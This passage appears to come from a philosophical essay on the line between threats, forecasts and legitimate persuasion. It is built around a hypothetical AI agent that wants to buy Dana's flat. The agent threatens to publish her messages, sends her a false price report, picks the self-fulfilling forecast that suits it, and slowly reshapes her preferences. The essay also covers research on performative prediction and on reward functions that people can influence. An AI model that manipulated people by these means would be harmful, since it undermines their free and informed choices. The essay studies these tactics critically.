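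The economist Thomas Schelling drew a similar line in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) by asking whether the speaker would have a reason to carry out the act once the other side had refused. A shopkeeper who says he will match a rival's price cut is giving a warning, because matching it would be in his financial interest anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would rather not strike, even after the employer refuses, so it has to bind itself somehow or the employer won't believe it. In a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes*, Schelling says that someone making a threat must "rearrange or display his own incentives" to show that he would follow through. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, similarly argues that the point of a threat is to change the conditions under which the hearer decides. The shopkeeper only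 tells his rival about conditions that already exist.

When the speaker deals with many people, Schelling's question has to leave out any incentive that exists only because the act frightens others, since carrying out one threat makes the rest more credible. Suppose that exposing Dana's messages after she refuses would cost the agent £5,000 but make each of a hundred other owners one percentage point more likely to sell. If a sale is worth £10,000 to the agent, exposing the messages would bring in £10,000 on average. Without the restriction, the agent would have a reason to carry out its threat and could say that it was merely reporting its incentives.

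### The Gissel test

American labour law depends on this distinction because employers may argue against a union but may not threaten the workers voting on it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co* (1969). The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the law, had ruled against several employers, including a company called Sinclair. Sinclair had told its workers that its finances were precarious, that the "strike-happy" union would probably have to strike, that a strike would probably shut the plant, and that they would struggle to find other jobs. It argued that the Constitution protected these statements.

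The Court disagreed. It held that an employer may predict the effects of a union, but his prediction must rest on objective fact and concern "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". He may also announce a decision he has already made to close if the union wins. If he implies that he might act on his own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, he is making a threat. Sincerely believing his own prediction isn't enough to make it permissible. Sinclair had no support for its assumption that the union would have to strike, since the union hadn't yet made any demands. The company also admitted that it had no basis for blaming unions for other closures in the area.

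The test has two requirements, one about control and one about evidence, which the First Circuit separated in *National Labor Relations Board v. C. J. Pearson Co* (1969). An employer who says he will inflict unnecessary harm is threatening retaliation. An employer who says without evidence that a harm outside his control is likely isn't threatening retaliation, but his statement is still improper. Dana's agent violates the control requirement when it threatens to publish her messages and the evidence requirement when it sends the false report about prices.

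As worded, the permission to announce a decision already made seems to protect an employer who commits himself to closing in order to frighten his workers, and then truthfully tells them about the decision. Nozick would call that a threat, because the employer made the decision for its effect on them. A court could fix this weakness by asking why he made it.

Two 2026 decisions about Starbucks show how courts now apply the test. Judge Smith (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Starbucks Corporation versus National Labor Relations Board*, upheld the Board's finding against a manager who told an employee that staff risked losing free tuition and health benefits in union negotiations. Starbucks had complete control of those benefits, so a reasonable employee could take the manager to mean that Starbucks would bargain punitively, whether she said "could" or "would". But the court rejected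 the Board's finding that another manager made a threat by saying that a union wouldn't bring better working conditions. Predicting that a union will achieve nothing is a threat only if the employer implies that it will make that happen.

Three months later, in another *Starbucks Corporation versus National Labor Relations Board*, Judge Higginson (2026) considered a manager who described the company's maternity leave to a pregnant employee, then said that benefits "could not be guaranteed" if the employee was interested in organising. The court agreed with the Board that this was a threat. The manager could lawfully have explained that in bargaining both sides make proposals, have to agree, and may trade existing benefits away. The same manager told a shift supervisor that she had shortened the opening hours to relieve the pressure the union was putting on people. The court found that this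 was not a threat, partly because the supervisor knew that the store was short of staff.

The court asked what a reasonable employee in the hearer's position would have understood, and it didn't require evidence that the pregnant employee felt threatened. This test protects people who are hard to frighten. It may protect Dana less, because her agent could choose a remark that would alarm only her. If she had once lost a home to a flood, a casual comment about the drains might be very effective, though a reasonable owner without her history would find nothing alarming in it.

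In November 2024, the Board also extended the test to predictions that a union will harm the relationship between individual employees and their employer, according to the NLRB's *Board Restores Prior Standard Governing Employer Statements about Unionization's Impact*. A 1985 decision had treated most of these predictions as lawful. The extension may not last. The National Law Review reports that the dissenting member considered it non-binding because it made no difference to the result. Law360's *Siren Retail Corporation dba Starbucks v. National Labor Relations Board* shows that the Board was still defending its ruling in another appeals court in January 2026. The Board has since gained a Republican majority, which overturned a different precedent in September 2026, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026).

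### When little is beyond the forecaster's control

A coffee company controls its employees' benefits but not the price of coffee, so a court can usually tell which of its predictions are about things it controls. This gets harder as the forecaster becomes more powerful. If an agent could prevent almost any harm, almost all of its true forecasts of harm would also be statements about what it was going to do or allow.

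Suppose the agent tells Dana that the flat will be worth £40,000 less by next summer if she keeps it. The forecast could be true for several reasons.

The agent may own twenty other flats in Dana's building and plan to sell them all in the spring because it needs the cash. It would cause the fall in price, but would do so whether or not she sold. Or a developer may be about to put up a tower that blocks her light. The agent could get the plans changed with one phone call but won't make it, so it is declining to prevent a loss that somebody else is causing. Or the agent may have a policy of selling all its flats in any building where an owner turns it down. It adopted the policy because owners who know about it tend to sell.

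On Nozick's view, only the policy makes the forecast a threat. But the agent controls the outcome in all three cases, so a strict reading of "beyond his control" would forbid it from mentioning the tower. That would be bad for Dana, who would want to know. The Court's exception for decisions already made might allow the forecast about the spring sale, but it might equally allow the one based on the policy, which the agent also settled in advance.

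A better test is whether the agent would do, or allow, the same thing if the prospect of it could not influence anyone. The agent would still sell its flats for cash and ignore the tower, but it would have no reason to keep the policy. The test also covers the incentive to expose Dana's messages as an example to other owners, because that incentive would disappear if other owners took no notice.

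Failing to prevent a harm can therefore be part of a threat. If the agent would make the phone call for any other owner, but holds back because the tower might get Dana to sell, it is using its inaction to influence her. If it is simply indifferent, telling her so isn't a threat, though the agent may still wrong her if it owed her the call.

The agent's true reasons may be hard to establish from outside, especially if it can always give a respectable one. The Starbucks decision in September offers a partial remedy. Once the Board had shown that the manager's statement was coercive, Starbucks had to show that the facts supported the statement. A regulator could demand something similar from Dana's agent. If the agent says it sells flats only when it needs cash, it should be able to point to buildings where it sold without first making anyone an offer.

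### Forecasts that stay true when people hear them

A forecaster can also change an outcome just by publishing a forecast. People may respond in ways that make the forecast false, which once led some social scientists to doubt that anyone could make correct public predictions about human affairs. Two papers from 1954 showed that a public prediction can be correct even when people respond to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered markets in which a published price forecast changes what producers do and therefore the price. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, Herbert Simon considered polls that affect how people vote.

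Suppose a candidate's share of the vote, *V*, depends on the share that a pollster publishes, *P*, so that *V* = *f*(*P*). To be accurate, the pollster must publish a figure for which *P* = *f*(*P*). At least one such figure exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, and both shares lie between 0% and 100%. On a square graph with *P* along the bottom and *V* up the side, *f* is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch or cross the diagonal where *P* and *V* are equal. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

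For example, suppose the candidate would get 48% without a poll, and there is a mild bandwagon effect, so that *V* = 48 + 0.2(*P* − 50). If the pollster publishes 48%, the candidate gets 47.6%, so the poll is slightly wrong. If the pollster publishes 47.5%, the candidate gets exactly 47.5%.

This result doesn't apply to the voter who always defies a yes-or-no forecast, because her response jumps between yes and no. It may apply if the forecast is a probability. If her chance of voting yes is 1 − *q* when she hears a forecast of *q*, then a forecast of 50% is correct.

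Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a self-consistent forecast can exist, but not that a forecaster can find it. Finding one requires knowing how people will respond to each forecast that might be announced, and Dana's agent has a model of those responses. The theorem also allows more than one self-consistent forecast, and when there are several, the agent can choose which to announce.

### Twenty per cent or eighty per cent

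Suppose Dana takes the agent's forecasts seriously. If she hears that she will probably sell, she stops repairing the kitchen and starts looking at other flats. If she hears that she will probably stay, she orders new tiles. The table gives her chance of selling for each forecast she might hear.

| What the agent tells Dana | Her chance of selling once she has heard it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% |
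| 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 85% |

If the agent tells her that she has a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of selling, she then has that chance. Each forecast is accurate, so a rule that the agent must give accurate forecasts doesn't determine which one it gives. It will say 80%, because its goal is to get the flat. This raises her chance of selling exactly as much as the false report that prices will fall, without the agent having to lie.

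An audit wouldn't catch it either. If the agent told a hundred owners like Dana that they had an 80% chance of selling, about eighty would sell, and if it told them 20%, about twenty would. Its record would look excellent either way. Owen King and Mayli Mertens argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023) that self-fulfilling prophecies typically arise from a mistake about how a prediction relates to what it predicts, and that the mistake then goes unnoticed because the prediction comes true. Suppose doctors predict that a comatose patient won't recover, and withdraw life support for that reason. He dies, and the prediction counts as correct even if he would have recovered with treatment.

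Dana's agent doesn't make this mistake, because it knows what its forecast will do. But King and Mertens also argue that self-fulfilling prophecies make it hard to hold anyone accountable for the results. This applies even more to the agent, which can point to its record and say that it only told Dana the truth about herself. The 80% figure was true, but no fact about Dana made it true until the agent said it. She also learned nothing from the forecast about whether selling was a good idea.

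The agent could show Dana the whole table, but it would do so only if that made a sale likely enough. She would at least learn that neither figure described a settled outcome, and she could then think about the flat instead of the forecast.

### What training for accuracy does

An agent can have this kind of effect without wanting the flat. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues studied models that change the data they are meant to predict. They call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that arise once people have responded to it. They call it "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error of any model when each is judged on the data it would produce. These needn't be the same model.

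Developers often retrain a model on fresh data after releasing it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. For a single forecast judged by its squared error, the response is weak enough if each extra percentage point in the forecast changes the outcome by less than one point. Dana's response is too strong, because each extra point between 40% and 60% raises her chance of selling by 1.5 points. If a forecaster started by telling owners like her 60%, 65% of them would sell, and repeated revisions would eventually bring the forecast to 80%. A forecaster that started at 40% would end at 20%. Neither would have tried to influence anyone, but the starting guess would have determined whether most of the owners sold.

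Rewarding accuracy directly doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a sale counts as 1 and no sale as 0, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between its forecast and the result. An accurate forecast of *p* has an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for both 20% and 80%. If Dana's upper figure had been 90%, its penalty would have been only 0.09, and the forecaster could have lowered its penalty by pushing her towards selling, because that would have made her easier to predict.

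The forecaster can even gain by being inaccurate. If Dana's response follows straight lines between the figures in the table, telling her 95% gives her about an 84% chance of selling and an average penalty of about 0.149, which is lower than for either accurate forecast. Telling her 5% does equally well. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed that for yes-or-no questions, if a forecast's influence is limited, one can design a score that keeps the forecaster's best answer as close as one likes to a self-consistent one. They also showed that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes. Even a perfect score of this kind wouldn't determine which self-consistent answer Dana should hear.

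Another approach is to measure the forecaster's influence. *Performative Power* (2022), by Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, defines a platform's power as the most it can change its users, on average, by changing its algorithm. Dana's forecaster can change her chance of selling by 70 percentage points if it is allowed to say anything, and by 60 if it is allowed to say only what will be accurate, so requiring accuracy removes little of its power over her.

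The agent can also use that power to make a threat. Suppose buyers trust the agent so much that flats in Dana's building will sell for £300,000 if it forecasts £300,000, and for £240,000 if it forecasts £240,000. The agent tells Dana that it will publish the lower forecast unless she sells to it first. If she refuses and the agent publishes that forecast, the forecast would be accurate, and the agent could support it with excellent evidence about how buyers behave. The agent would still be carrying out a threat, because it would have chosen the lower figure to punish her for refusing.

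### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, proposes a way to remove a forecaster's incentive to influence people. The forecaster is an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. It writes down its answer, and a random event then determines whether anyone will read it. If the event erases the answer, the operators wait for the result and score the oracle on how close it came. If people read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed reward whatever it said. It can therefore improve its score only by predicting what will happen when nobody reads its answer.

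For Dana, such an oracle would output 20%, her chance of selling if the agent does nothing. Outputting 80% wouldn't improve its score, because an answer that nobody reads can't persuade her. With ten thousand owners, the operators might erase one forecast in a hundred and score the oracle on those hundred cases. They would have to make sure those owners didn't learn the forecast some other way, perhaps from a similar oracle whose answers people did read.

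The oracle's answers can be wrong once people read them. If it predicts that a bridge will collapse, engineers may repair the bridge. The chance to make that repair is a good reason to read the forecast, but the forecast doesn't show how safe the bridge will be afterward. Someone who wants to know that needs a self-consistent forecast, one that stays correct after it is announced. If there are several, they also have to decide which one to ask for.

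The proposal also constrains only the oracle. An agent that wanted Dana's flat could ask the oracle how owners behave when nobody tells them anything, run its own experiments on how they respond to forecasts, and then give her a forecast of 80%.

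## Is a choice voluntary if the persuasion could not have been resisted?

The sound argument has a 99% chance of getting Dana to sell. Some people would object to it for that reason alone, because a choice she had almost no chance of avoiding hardly seems hers. They are using resistibility as a test of voluntariness, so the less able she was to resist, the less voluntary her choice. We can apply this test without setting a baseline or deciding which statements are lies, and it seems to explain why we excuse people who give in under torture.

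### Desires too strong to withstand

In 1973, Harry Frankfurt made irresistibility a condition of coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a coercive threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that the victim will comply whether or not he thinks it reasonable to do so. Coercion is supposed to remove responsibility, and Frankfurt thought a threat could do that only by overpowering the victim's will. On this view, if the victim weighs the threat and sensibly gives in, the decision is unpleasant but still his own.

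Few philosophers have accepted Frankfurt's condition. Many people respond to threats calmly, and a bank manager who thinks for a moment before opening the safe has surely been coerced. Under Frankfurt's condition, offers can also be coercive. He is willing to say that an offer coerces someone who longs for the benefit so badly that he can't refuse it, and who resents being moved by that longing.

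Joel Feinberg holds that pressure on a person's will can make her choice unfree without being irresistible. He measures the pressure by how frightening and unwelcome she finds the threat. This measure separates the threat to publish Dana's messages from the sound argument in her table, which the probabilities can't do. She dreads the publication, but the argument needn't frighten her at all, although it works more often.

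Feinberg's measure has awkward results too. If someone is terrified of being patted on the back, a threat to pat her counts as coercion. That may be right when the person making the threat knows about the terror, as an agent with a response model would. The measure's implications for temptation are harder to accept. Wealth, fame or love can put as much pressure on people as a threat does, but few of us would excuse a crime because the bribe was enormous.

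Frankfurt's view also needs an account of what makes a desire irresistible. The account must distinguish a desire that a person could not have resisted from one that she merely did not resist. In *Irresistible desires* (1990), Alfred Mele complained that philosophers had paid little attention to what makes desires irresistible, although they routinely treat acts arising from such desires as compelled. He argued that a popular analysis was fatally flawed and offered a new one. Michael Smith, in *Irresistible impulse*, considers the conjecture that an impulse is irresistible if it is so strong that the person could not have had a stronger desire to outweigh it. But people also resist desires without having a stronger one, by leaving the room or thinking about something else.

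### Would not, could not, could not be expected to

Suppose a model gives three owners the same 99% chance of selling today. Ana has read a letter whose argument convinces her. She could put it down at any time, but she would not resist. Beth has a severe phobia of spiders, and the buyer has tipped a box of them onto the table and locked the door until she signs. If her panic is bad enough, she could not resist. Carol has heard that somebody will hurt her son if she refuses. She could resist, since she is calm and understands her options, but nobody could reasonably expect her to.

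The forecast shows that each owner very probably would not hold out, but not that they could not. Almost everyone would swap a £10 note for a £20 note, though almost everyone could decline. The remaining 1% does not show that an owner could have resisted either, since it may only reflect the chance that the letter gets lost or the buyer's car breaks down.

A better response model could also predict what each owner would do if somebody offered her £1,000 to wait until tomorrow. If Ana's chance of signing today drops from 99% to 5%, she was evidently able to wait. If Beth's stays at 99%, that is some evidence that she was unable to wait, though she may not care about the money. Evidence about ability therefore comes from what a person would do if her reasons were different, which a single forecast doesn't include.

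Carol's case depends on how much one may ask of a parent, which no further forecast would settle. The standard a court adopts will also affect how often people receive such threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if the law is lenient toward people who do harm under threat, giving in becomes more reasonable and threats become more useful. In contract law, leniency has the opposite effect, because a buyer gains little by threatening Carol if a court will cancel the sale.

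Someone may also be able to refuse but not to change the outcome. If a bouncer tells a drinker to leave or be carried out, she can refuse to walk, but she will end up on the pavement either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that her walking out may be no more voluntary than if he had carried her. Dana can change the outcome by refusing, as long as the agent can't get the flat without her signature.

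### Influences that are easy to refuse

A determined person could resist most everyday influences. In *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013), the bioethicist Yashar Saghai set a higher standard for nudges, the small influences that governments and companies use to steer people without removing options or making threats. He requires that a person be able to oppose a nudge without effort if she doesn't want what it promotes. She must be able to notice the pressure and stop herself from going along with it, and her circumstances must not undermine either ability. He lists things that typically undermine them, such as time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction and deference to authority.

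Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria passes the test, but a television advertisement that reads out a drug's side effects in a monotone over pictures of butterflies fails, even though a careful viewer could still resist it. Saghai calls influences that fail the test "behavioural prods". The true but selected data that Dana receives when she is tired would be a prod, even though it persuades her less often than the sound argument does.

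In *Should 'nudge' be salvaged?*, Alan Wertheimer asked whether people could easily resist an influence and yet virtually always choose not to. If so, a high success rate doesn't show that the influence controls them. In his reply, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), Saghai revised his definition so that an influence is easy to resist unless something weakens the relevant capacities or makes them much harder to use. The definition doesn't depend on the success rate, so an argument that convinces 99% of its readers can still count as easy to resist if they read it at leisure.

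Wertheimer also doubts that truth affects resistibility. A campaign in Montana told students, accurately, that 81% of them had four or fewer drinks a week. Saghai thinks that an inflated figure would have been harder to resist, because students expect the authorities to be truthful. Wertheimer replies that the wish to fit in would influence students either way. He seems right, because a student who trusts the campaign will accept the true figure as readily as a false one. The falsity of an inflated figure therefore better explains what is wrong with it than any difference in resistibility.

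Two features of Saghai's test limit its use for Dana. For public policies, he asks whether the average member of the target group could easily resist, but Dana's agent writes for her alone. Saghai also assumes that the person has an existing aim that the influence opposes or supports. If Dana has never thought about selling, she may have no such aim to help her resist. Wertheimer gives the related case of a man who ignores his diabetes until he hears that it may cause impotence, and then wants to exercise. It is hard to say whether he could have resisted if he hadn't wanted to exercise, because the warning changed what he wanted.

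### Arguments a person cannot help accepting

Saghai exempts rational persuasion from this analysis. He thinks we may call an argument irresistible without implying that the person who presents it exerts irresistible pressure. Susan Wolf (1980) gives the best defence of that distinction in *Asymmetrical freedom*. She argues that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can be free and responsible even if they could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong is responsible only if they could have done better.

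Allen, in *Freedom and Reason*, discusses Wolf's main example, a man who has seen enough generosity to understand why it is good and now can't help being generous. Wolf thinks it would be absurd to deny him credit just because he couldn't have been mean. We praise people by saying that they couldn't hurt a fly. But the source of the inability matters. If he gave money away only because he needed to please his mother, he wouldn't deserve such praise. The generous man would also act differently if there were better reasons to do so, while a person acting from compulsion might not.

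Wolf adds that nobody has much reason to want the missing ability to resist. Suppose a surveyor proves to Dana that her building is subsiding and that her share of the repairs will cost more than her flat is worth. She checks the figures, understands them and can't bring herself to keep the flat. If she had a 50% chance of ignoring the proof, she would be worse at running her life and no freer. Persuasion that can't be resisted therefore doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary.

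Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, reject Wolf's asymmetry, but their argument does not undermine this conclusion. They discuss her 1990 book *Freedom within Reason*, in which a woman sees a boy drowning and is so committed to helping that she can't fail to jump in. They agree that she could deserve praise. Their counterexample adapts Frankfurt's story of the neuroscientist who never needs to intervene. Joe pushes a child off a pier of his own accord, and he is to blame even though an idle device in his brain would have made him do it had he wavered. They conclude that a person can be responsible for a good or bad act without having had an alternative, which helps Dana's agent even more than Wolf's view does.

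On Wolf's own view, the agent has a defence only if the argument was right. If it were irresistible but wrong, Dana would be as helpless as someone whose upbringing had left her unable to see why stealing is wrong. Two arguments could feel the same to her and have the same 99% success rate, yet she might be free in accepting only one of them. Wolf is also writing about praise and blame, so her view may not apply directly to selling a flat, which we rarely praise people for. Still, it would be strange if seeing a decisive reason left a rescuer responsible for her act but made Dana's agreement to a sale involuntary.

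### An irresistible case for either side

The surveyor's proof was the only good argument available. Suppose instead that the agent can write an irresistible case for selling and an equally irresistible one for keeping, using only true premises. Dana then believes whichever conclusion the agent chooses, even though she reads every step carefully.

There can be sound arguments both for selling the flat and for keeping it, because most practical arguments don't prove what Dana should do all things considered. If one did prove that she should sell, no sound argument could prove that she should keep it. But one argument may establish that selling would free £80,000 for her retirement, and another that she would lose the neighbours who look after her when she is ill. Both conclusions can be true, and she still has to weigh them. An agent that shows her only one of these arguments largely makes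 the decision for her.

Wolf's later view supports this objection. According to Fischer and Ravizza, she accepts that reason often permits more than one course of action, and she thinks a responsible person must be able to appreciate the reasons for each. If reason permits either choice in Dana's case, an argument that makes one of them irresistible keeps her from seeing that she has two reasonable options.

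This suggests a symmetry test of whether the agent could have persuaded her of the opposite as easily. The table gives invented figures for two versions of Dana's situation, with the agent limited to true premises and a page of text.

| Chance that Dana sells after reading | If the building is subsiding | If the reasons are evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| The best case for selling | 99% | 99% |
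| The best case for keeping | 90% | 2% |
| Both | 98% | 50% |

The case for selling is equally irresistible in both situations. If the building is subsiding, the agent's choice of side changes her chance of selling by nine percentage points, so the facts largely determine what she does. If the reasons are balanced, its choice changes her chance by 97 points. (The test differs from asking whether a message would change if the facts did. An agent could report every fact faithfully and still decide which of them to make vivid.)

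The test's result depends on which methods the agent is allowed to use. If it could lie, it might talk Dana into keeping even a subsiding flat, and the surveyor's proof would then fail the test even though nothing is wrong with it. Passing the test doesn't show that an influence is legitimate either. Dana may have an exaggerated fear of falling prices and no matching fear that would make her stay, so the agent could exploit the fear to make her sell but couldn't persuade her to stay. And if the agent could have persuaded her either way, the decision may just be close, in which case an honest adviser could have done the same. The honest adviser, however, would show her the case for each option.

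A more basic objection is that the test depends on what the agent could have done, while the idle device in Joe's brain suggests that unused powers don't make an act less one's own. If Dana has understood a decisive proof, it seems irrelevant that the agent could have fooled her into rejecting it. But when the reasons are balanced, the agent has used its power by choosing, for its own purposes, which side she would hear, and that choice is part of how she came to sell. The symmetry test works best as a measure of how much that choice mattered. A large gap is a good reason to show her the other case before she signs.

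Researchers could not run the test on Dana by experiment, because reading one case would affect how she read the other. They could give opposite cases to two groups of similar owners, but the results would be averages, which are weak evidence about her.

### How persuasive AI is now

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that used 19 language models, with 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These gains are relative, so 51% would turn an eight-point shift in opinion into a twelve-point one. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The researchers also checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made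 them less accurate.

The best comparison of AI and human persuaders is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers paid £140 an hour, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed participants' opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

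| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

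The AI seems to persuade more than debaters because it writes more. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up.

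A flood of claims may leave people too little time to notice when something is wrong, which Saghai requires them to be able to do if influence is to count as resistible. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possibility but report some evidence against it. Opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, and the AI's effects didn't fade faster than those of human persuaders. Whatever the explanation, these participants were not like Wolf's generous man, who responds to good reasons because they are good. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite other experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and to reject them, which suggests that it can persuade about equally well in either direction. They cite work by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* (2025) as evidence that it can shift voters' preferences too.

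### How far this is from irresistible

A shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so it can't be read as a 13% chance of changing someone's mind. Of those who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. The 48% figure is more useful for comparison with Dana's table. About half still did not support the policy, on questions where changing one's answer had no consequences. Selling a home has much larger consequences, and no experiment has tested whether AI can talk people into it.

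The experiments also measure only what people do when nobody has given them a reason to resist, so even a 99% success rate would not have shown that they couldn't resist. Experimenters could learn more by warning some participants that the AI had been assigned its side at random, or by letting them wait until the next day to decide, and measuring how much the effect shrank.

Making more claims is unlikely, on its own, to make an AI's persuasion irresistible. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with about four extra points of opinion change. At that rate, an AI would need more than half a million claims in one conversation to move opinion by 50 points. But a stronger system might find better arguments instead of more of them, and the experiments can't show how much more persuasive that would make it. The most recent conversations took place in May 2026, and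 developers have released more capable models since.

The effects also fade. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading protects Dana less than it protects a voter with a year to think, because the persuasion only has to last until she signs. The experiments also don't show what happens when one system talks to the same person week after week, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

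## What if the influence slowly changes what a person wants?

Suppose Dana's agent plans to get a sale over two years instead of this month. Every week it sends her an accurate, well-written piece about somebody who sold their home and now rents and travels. She enjoys the pieces and could stop reading them at any time. Each one raises her chance of selling by a little over half a percentage point, so the chance rises from 20% to 80% over the two years. By then she finds her old attachment to the flat rather stuffy. She sells gladly and is grateful for the pieces.

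It is hard to find a fault here using the earlier tests. The agent makes no threat and removes no option, so there is no loss to measure against a baseline. Each piece is easy to resist. The pieces are one-sided, but the agent could include some sellers' regrets and still change Dana's tastes through familiarity. The agent certainly steers her, but a devoted teacher steers students too. Kane's concept of covert nonconstraining control describes the result, but we can't use it to identify which of the hundred or so pieces wronged her. Asking Dana is also a problem, because the agent has already changed the wants she would judge by.

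### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to challenge the idea that a society should simply give people what they want. Keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't seem to harm him if he no longer wants them, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Philosophers call a preference formed this way an adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, this change happens without the fox's awareness and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

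Elster contrasted this with deliberate character planning. A Stoic who trains himself to want less also ends up content with what he has, but he chose to change and knows how he did it. Dana's case fits neither description, because someone else planned her change of character.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live. Someone who has been poor all her life may have learned to want very little, and may say she is content while she is hungry. Sen and Nussbaum look instead at what a person can do and be, such as whether she can eat properly, read or leave the house safely.

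Other philosophers think this goes too far. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. A violinist who will never be a soloist may come to love teaching, and nobody should tell her that she actually wants something else. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by how the person herself judges them. Serene Khader warns against assuming that deprived people can't judge their own interests. A woman who accepts an unequal marriage may be taking the best terms available to her, and would ask for more if she could get it. Khader is suspicious only of preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably give up in better ones.

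These warnings are sensible, but they don't help Dana much. She approves of her new preference, so it passes Bruckner's test. Khader's test doesn't apply, because renting and travelling is a good way to live. The agent has moved Dana from one good life to another that suits the agent.

### Whose preferences should an agent serve?

An agent that didn't want the flat could produce the same change by trying to please her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how. The usual mathematical model of a decision-maker has states of the world, actions, probabilities that each action leads to each new state, and one fixed function that scores the results. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own scoring function, and the agent's actions can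 change the cognitive state as well as the world.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores this at −100, but the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is positive by the third showing.

Dana's case involves only two years and two sets of preferences. Each number is the value she places on a year of one kind of life.

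| | A year in her flat | A year renting |
|---|---|---|
| Dana as she is now | 10 | 4 |
| Dana once she has changed | 5 | 12 |

The agent can leave her alone. It can send her its weekly pieces for a year, during which her preferences change, and then arrange the sale. Or it can talk her into selling at once, and a year of renting will then change her preferences. The next table gives each plan's total score over the two years under three different sets of preferences.

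| Plan | Her present preferences | Her preferences at the time | Her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Change her, then sell | 14 | 22 | 17 |
| Sell at once | 8 | 16 | 24 |

An agent that serves her present preferences leaves her alone. An agent that serves whatever preferences she has at the time changes her preferences first and then gets her to sell the flat, because she gets 10 from her last year in the flat and 12 from her first year of renting. An agent that serves her final preferences gets her to sell at once. She will dislike the first year of renting but later consider it well spent.

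Two of the three objectives therefore reward changing Dana, because she is easier to please afterwards. If renting were worth only 9 to her, none of the three agents would change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that both objectives resemble existing practice. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time is scored by each user's preferences at the moment of clicking. Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply, when it has already affected them.

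Serving a person's present preferences can trap them, even though it looks safest in Dana's case. If a man called Charlie currently endorses unhealthy habits of thought, a therapy chatbot built to satisfy his present preferences will encourage those habits, even if he would soon have come to question them. This objective can also change people. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

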